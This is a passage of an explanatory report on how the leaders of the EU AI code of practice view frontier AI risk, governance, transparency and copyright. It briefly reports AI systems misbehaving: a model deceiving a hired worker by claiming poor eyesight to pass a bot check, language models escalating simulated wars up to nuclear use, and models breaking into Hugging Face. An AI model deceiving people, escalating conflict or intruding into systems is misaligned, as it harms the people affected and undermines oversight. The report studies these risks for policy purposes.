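In his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*), Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, a shared system for reporting incidents, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy.

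These demands go well beyond the code Bengio helped to write, which lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. He now wants outsiders to be convinced before training begins. The two positions are compatible, because the chairs could only fill in the detail of an existing law, but the code clearly doesn't include everything he thinks is necessary.

By October Bengio doubted that governments would regulate in time. In an open letter, he asks employees who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of releasing the next model. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and if they left, the companies might carry on with fewer people willing to object. Bengio also has an interest in the matter, since LawZero is recruiting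 and the letter invites readers to join it or similar groups. In late November, CBS News quoted him as still warning, "We're racing towards huge dangers".

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, was published on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to AAP (2026).

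As IISD summarises it, the report sorts risks into three categories:

- Malicious use, which covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and possible loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The third label can mislead readers who know the AI Act. All four risks the code specifies are systemic risks under the Act, but the report places them mostly under malicious use and malfunctions.

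The report found growing concern about the misuse of AI for deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It is more cautious about loss of control than Bengio, its chair. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it found that systems had become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control remained. The report came out five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it doesn't include the evidence that Bengio has stressed most since.

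The report differs from Bengio's own opinions partly because it has a different purpose. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy notes, whereas Bengio has called for licensing and a slower pace. Its contributors also disagree with each other. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology. Statements that both can accept are better evidence of what researchers agree on than any speech by Bengio, but they tend to leave out the most alarming and least certain claims.

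### Daniel Privitera and a strategy for Europe

Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of Group 3, was lead writer of the first edition, and the 2026 edition lists him as a contributor. He runs the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin. His most substantial recent project is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote between May and September 2026 without funding from any company, government or EU institution.

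As the strategy's Editorial Lead, Privitera settled disagreements about its content and took final responsibility for it. The strategy is therefore a reasonable guide to his views, although others did much of the drafting. Bengio sat on its Senior Expert Council, whose members reviewed drafts and gave advice. The strategy is a weaker guide to his views, because it states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

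The strategy warns of AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks, and of loss of control. But it gives as much weight to the danger that, even if the world avoids those disasters, the wealth and influence AI creates could end up almost entirely outside Europe. Its central aim is guaranteed access to frontier AI. It concentrates on securing access to foreign models rather than building European ones, because a successful European project would cost so much.

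Stanciuc (2026), writing for the news site The Next Web, reports two of the main recommendations. The first is that Europe should raise its share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. If world capacity only doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has now. The second is that a group of willing member states should use Europe's hold over parts of the supply chain, above all the machines for making advanced chips that the Dutch company ASML produces.

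This is in slight tension with Bengio's call to slow down, since more data centres in Europe could mean one more competitor. He partly addressed this when he told Wiblin that middle powers such as Canada, Britain and the EU could lead by specialising in safety, and that a coalition of countries would be harder for one bad actor to capture than a single company or government. The strategy's recommendations fit that plan if Europe uses its capacity and leverage to bargain for safer AI, but work against it if Europe joins the race.

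### Nitarshan Rajkumar and the leaders of Group 2

Nitarshan Rajkumar, the other vice-chair of Group 3, helped found the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which publishes the report that Bengio chairs. His research addresses a problem for regulators, who can't manage the risks of AI agents if they don't know where people are using them or for what. He and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Group 4, co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) with Chan, Ezell and others. It assesses three remedies. Agents could carry identifiers, companies could monitor them in real time, and companies could keep logs of what they do. It also discusses how these records could threaten users' privacy and give more power to whoever holds them.

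Matthias Samwald, who chaired Group 2, has studied how researchers measure AI's abilities. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which he wrote with Ott and colleagues, examined 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision. Many quickly approached saturation, where the best systems score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Performance on some tasks also jumped without warning. Both findings matter for the code because it relies on companies testing their models at points they choose in advance. A saturated test can't measure further gains in a dangerous ability, and a sudden jump may happen between tests. Samwald works on AI for science and medicine, where knowledge that helps people design treatments can sometimes also help them design weapons.

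Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of Group 2, worked on standards for frontier AI at Oxford. Standards will probably matter for longer than the code, because the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised European standard is available. The people who write that standard will again have to decide how much testing is enough.

Alexander Zacherl, the other vice-chair, had a background in practical evaluation before he worked on the code. His work on autonomous systems at the UK institute is the kind of testing most relevant to Bengio's fourth step, because it measures what a model can do without help. The explainer on his website is a joint text, so it doesn't show where his own views might differ from those of the other chairs and vice-chairs.

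## What have the leaders of the governance, transparency and copyright groups said about frontier AI risk?

Marietje Schaake, who chaired Group 4, worries more about the companies that control AI models than about what the models might do on their own. In *The Tech Coup* (2024), she argues that a few technology companies have taken over work that democratic states used to do, and that this itself endangers democracy.

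### Schaake on corporate power

In the podcast interview *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), Schaake says that "digitization often means privatization". She argues that executives end up making decisions about national security, discrimination and who gets to take part in the economy, with profit as their incentive and few independent checks. In a later interview, Carducci's *From currency to defence, from rights to politics*, she gives the example of security, where many conflicts now have a digital component and companies therefore make decisions about attack and defence that used to belong to the state and its intelligence services.

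In Semafor's *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, she says she opposes "unchecked corporate power", whether it belongs to a giant company or a small spyware maker. She isn't hostile to technology, and she proposes remedies including limits on anti-democratic technologies, publicly owned digital infrastructure and much more transparency.

"Coup" is a strong word for some of this, because governments often handed the work over willingly. Schaake accepts that outsourcing played a part. Outsourcing also makes the problem easier to fix, since a government that buys a service can change the terms or buy it elsewhere. She wants European governments to use their purchasing power this way.

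Her clearest statement on catastrophic risk comes from a Dutch magazine interview, Willemse's *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023). She said she didn't belong to the "alarmist school" that fears the end of the world, but she took seriously the possibility that systems could escape their makers' control. She described a test in which a model hired a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, claiming to have poor eyesight. She said the model did this without instructions, but the testers had helped it a good deal. She was most bothered that companies held nearly all the relevant information, so nobody independent could check the alarming claims, some of which came from eminent people.

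This view is closer to agnosticism than to scepticism, and it gives her a reason to want outside scrutiny whether or not the claims are true. She made a related point in a 2023 Financial Times column, *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, comparing AI executives who offer to shape the rules with a bank chief telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

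The safety chapter that Schaake helped write only partly meets her concern. Signatories must report their risk assessments to the AI Office, so a regulator can check them. But they have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only "as necessary", according to the copy of the code on Zacherl's website. Academics and the public, whom she had wanted to bring into the discussion, still depend largely on what companies choose to release.

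### Schaake on loosening the EU's rules

In April 2025, three months before the final code, Schaake and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute criticised the Commission's plans to simplify its technology laws. Their Social Europe article, *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (2025), argues that deregulation would probably help large established companies more than start-ups. They were also concerned that, because Europe relies on American chips and cloud computing, the US government or the companies could make access conditional on lighter regulation.

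The Commission presented its digital omnibus, a package to simplify the rules on data, cybersecurity and AI, on 19 November 2025. It estimates that the package will save €1.2 billion a year in administrative costs. Schaake's article came out seven months earlier, so she was criticising the package's direction rather than its contents. No detailed comment by her on the final text has been found.

Parliament adopted the AI part of the omnibus in June 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels mostly gave itself more time. She was disappointed, as Schaake was, even though she thinks the AI Act overregulates, which is roughly the opposite of Schaake's view. The omnibus didn't delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so it affected Schaake's area of work less than she might have feared.

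In the October 2025 podcast, she also said that mere doubt about whether the EU would enforce its laws was already eroding their credibility. She said the US government had attacked the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, far more fiercely than the AI Act, and that American companies had backed the code because they wanted European customers. She told Carducci there was a real risk that Europe would weaken its digital rules in exchange for lower tariffs.

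Schaake, by then international policy director at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, was still making the same case in May 2026. In *Scaling Laws*, Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026) discuss her fear that the "rule of code" is replacing the rule of law.

### Anderljung and the case for frontier regulation

Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Group 4, has a more direct interest in dangerous capabilities. While drafting the code, he was director of policy and research at GovAI, a British organisation that researches AI governance, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. He had earlier advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI regulation. Neither he nor the other six people in this section are known to have later taken a post at an AI developer or regulator.

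His best-known paper is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which he wrote with Barnhart, Korinek and others. It argues that the most capable models need rules of their own because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because developers can't reliably stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and because those abilities spread quickly when others copy, steal or download models. Checking a finished product before sale therefore isn't enough. The paper proposes three building blocks:

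- **Standards** for developing and deploying frontier models, which experts would write and keep updating. The paper's first suggestions include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and monitoring afterwards.
- **Visibility** for regulators, through registration, reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance**, which could range from voluntary certification to fines or a licence that a developer needs before it can deploy a model, or even train one.

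The EU now has a version of each. The code supplies detailed standards, companies' reports give the AI Office visibility, and the Commission can impose fines. The EU has no general licensing system, so providers don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

Critics objected that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams that newcomers can't. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which added to the concern. Anderljung and his co-authors acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules in their own favour. Their main answer was to apply the rules only to developers who could already pay for an enormous training run.

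I find that answer fairly convincing for 2023, but it depends on the scope staying narrow. The paper mentions 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold, ten times the AI Act's. The objection gets stronger as a fixed threshold covers more companies, a problem that Anderljung and the others who wrote the safety chapter raised with the Commission.

Anderljung's later work puts more weight on preparing society for capabilities that regulators can't contain. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi, Anderljung and colleagues argue that controlling models at the source will become harder as more developers learn to build them, so governments should also reduce the harm that a widely available capability can do. For instance, if many people can use AI to find software flaws, hospitals need to install fixes faster and recover from attacks more easily. This complements the 2023 argument,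 since restrictions on frontier models can give others time to adapt.

### Reuel and the tools of verification

Anka Reuel, the other vice-chair of Group 4, works on a practical problem with all such rules. Regulators often lack the technical means to tell whether a company is following them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, defines technical AI governance as analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It covers ways to assess models, give outsiders access to them, verify companies' claims and secure the systems against theft.

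Under the AI Act's computation threshold, a provider tells the AI Office how much computation it used, but an outsider can't easily confirm the figure without access to the data centre, the training records or a trustworthy log from the chips. A company's claim that it removed dangerous material from its training data is similarly hard to check. Better tools could let regulators check these claims without exposing trade secrets, but many don't yet exist in a usable form.

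*BetterBench* (2024), by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Quality varied widely. Most benchmarks didn't report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and outsiders couldn't easily reproduce the results.

Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release without more safeguards if it scores at least 60% on a 200-question test of biological knowledge. A new model scores 57%. Even if the questions are a random sample of the subject, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the company can't be confident that the model is below the threshold. A poor benchmark can make a company's criterion for acceptable risk look much more precise than it is.

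Her most direct contribution on catastrophic harm is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), which she wrote with Rivera, Mukobi and others. They had five language models play the leaders of simulated countries in a war game. All five escalated conflicts at times, in ways hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons. The models are now old and the game was much simpler than real diplomacy, so the study doesn't show how often a current system would do this. The results are still a good reason to test a model for escalation before giving it authority over military decisions.

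In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found that AI developers' own reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and that their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outside researchers covered some of these subjects better, but they can't see a company's training data or internal records.

### Bommasani, marginal risk and transparency

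Rishi Bommasani, the vice-chair for transparency, has contributed a widely used way of judging whether a model is dangerous by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. A chatbot that explains how a toxin works adds little risk if a library book has the same explanation. It adds a good deal if it corrects the mistakes that usually make amateurs fail.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, applies the idea to models that anyone can download. One of its examples is an attacker who uses such a model to find flaws in software. The analysis goes roughly like this:

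1. **Name the threat.** The model finds flaws automatically, and the attacker exploits them.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws.
3. **Look at existing defences.** Software companies search for flaws with similar tools, and some pay outsiders to report them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 there was little evidence that open models gave attackers much beyond the tools they had.
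5. **Ask how easily people could defend against it.** Defenders can use the same models, often with better access to the code.
6. **State the assumptions.** The conclusion holds only if, for example, defenders adopt the models about as quickly as attackers do.

The added risk therefore looked small at the time. Using the same method, Kapoor and colleagues found more cause for worry about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made them much easier to produce and there were few good defences. They also found that many studies of misuse had never compared the models with existing tools, so those studies couldn't show how much of the danger came from the models.

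Judgements about marginal risk can go out of date quickly. One made about cyberattacks in early 2024 is no longer reliable now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face, in July 2026. Regulators can also miss the total increase in risk if they compare each new model only with the one before. If each model adds 10% to what an attacker can do, every release looks tolerable, but after five releases the attacker can do 61% more. I think marginal risk is the right question for a decision about one model, provided that someone also tracks the total.

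Bommasani also helped create the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including data, computation and effects on users. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The averages aren't strictly comparable, since part of the fall may come from changes to the companies and indicators in the index, but companies had clearly not continued to become more open.

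The index measures what companies tell the public, while the transparency chapter that Bommasani wrote with Nuria Oliver mainly covers what they tell regulators and business customers. According to Zacherl, the chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing this information. A company could therefore comply with the chapter and still score badly on the index.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani was one of the lead writers of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), and Reuel contributed. The report warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. It recommends public transparency, third-party assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, under the principle "trust but verify".

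In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which includes several of these ideas. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Bommasani wrote the report with others, so its warning is only indirect evidence of his own opinion. His papers suggest that he takes severe risks seriously but wants evidence of how much a particular model adds to those risks before supporting restrictions on it.

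### Oliver and human-centred AI

Nuria Oliver, the co-chair for transparency, has concentrated on harms from systems already in use. *Ethical Machines* (2021), by Lepri, Oliver and Pentland, discusses the growing use of algorithms to decide who gets credit, a job or medical treatment. Such systems might be fairer than a tired or prejudiced official, but they can also invade privacy, discriminate, and leave people unable to find out why they were refused. The paper covers remedies in three areas: control over personal data, transparency and accountability, and fairness.

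Her work also covers subtler effects on judgement. In a 2024 experiment, Gulati, Oliver and colleagues showed more than 2,700 people photographs of faces with and without a beauty filter. Participants tended to rate the filtered faces as more attractive, intelligent and trustworthy. This is relevant to the manipulation risk in the code because it shows how a cheap and popular tool can exploit a bias that people don't notice in themselves. However, the scale is very different, and the effect doesn't require a frontier model.

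We found no statement by Oliver on existential risk. She sat on the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report, which discussed loss of control, but her role doesn't show how likely she thinks it is. Her published work suggests that she would want regulators to deal with discrimination and opacity whatever they decide about more extreme dangers.

### Peukert, Castets-Renard and the rightsholders

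The two leaders of the copyright chapter have no known public position on frontier risk either. Alexander Peukert's most relevant publication is *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a legal primer on the duties that his chapter later set out in detail. One difficulty is that copyright normally applies country by country, but under the AI Act a provider that sells a model in the EU should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law even if it trained the model elsewhere.

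Céline Castets-Renard has written more about rights. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act relied heavily on certification and technical standards, and in *Ex Ante Accountability of the AI Act* (2022), she and Philippe Besse questioned whether these would protect fundamental rights well enough. Even if a standard specifies how to measure an error rate, somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable when a system affects a person's liberty or livelihood.

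The copyright chapter drew some of the angriest criticism of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory traced how its wording changed. Earlier drafts asked companies to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". That draft made a similar change to a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright.

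The European Writers Council, which represents authors' organisations, thought this had the principle backwards. Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, said companies had used writers' books without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". The council wanted a list of every protected work used in training, because otherwise authors couldn't file complaints or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. It also complained to Commissioner Virkkunen that the procedure was rushed.

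The final chapter dropped the measure on other parties' datasets, but it requires signatories to use technical safeguards against infringing output and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Their web crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must skip sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. These crawling rules don't cover pirated books that a company gets from someone else's dataset, although ordinary copyright law still applies. On 30 July 2025, a large coalition of rightsholders called the code and the Commission's accompanying measures a missed opportunity.

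There is no known direct reply from Peukert or Castets-Renard, but the chapter's introduction addresses part of the criticism. In Zacherl's copy, signatories acknowledge that copyright law requires prior consent unless an exception applies, and that they remain responsible for checking that their policies comply with each member state's law. The two drafters had little power to meet the demand for a list of works, because the Act makes the public summary of training content a separate duty and the AI Office supplies the template for it.
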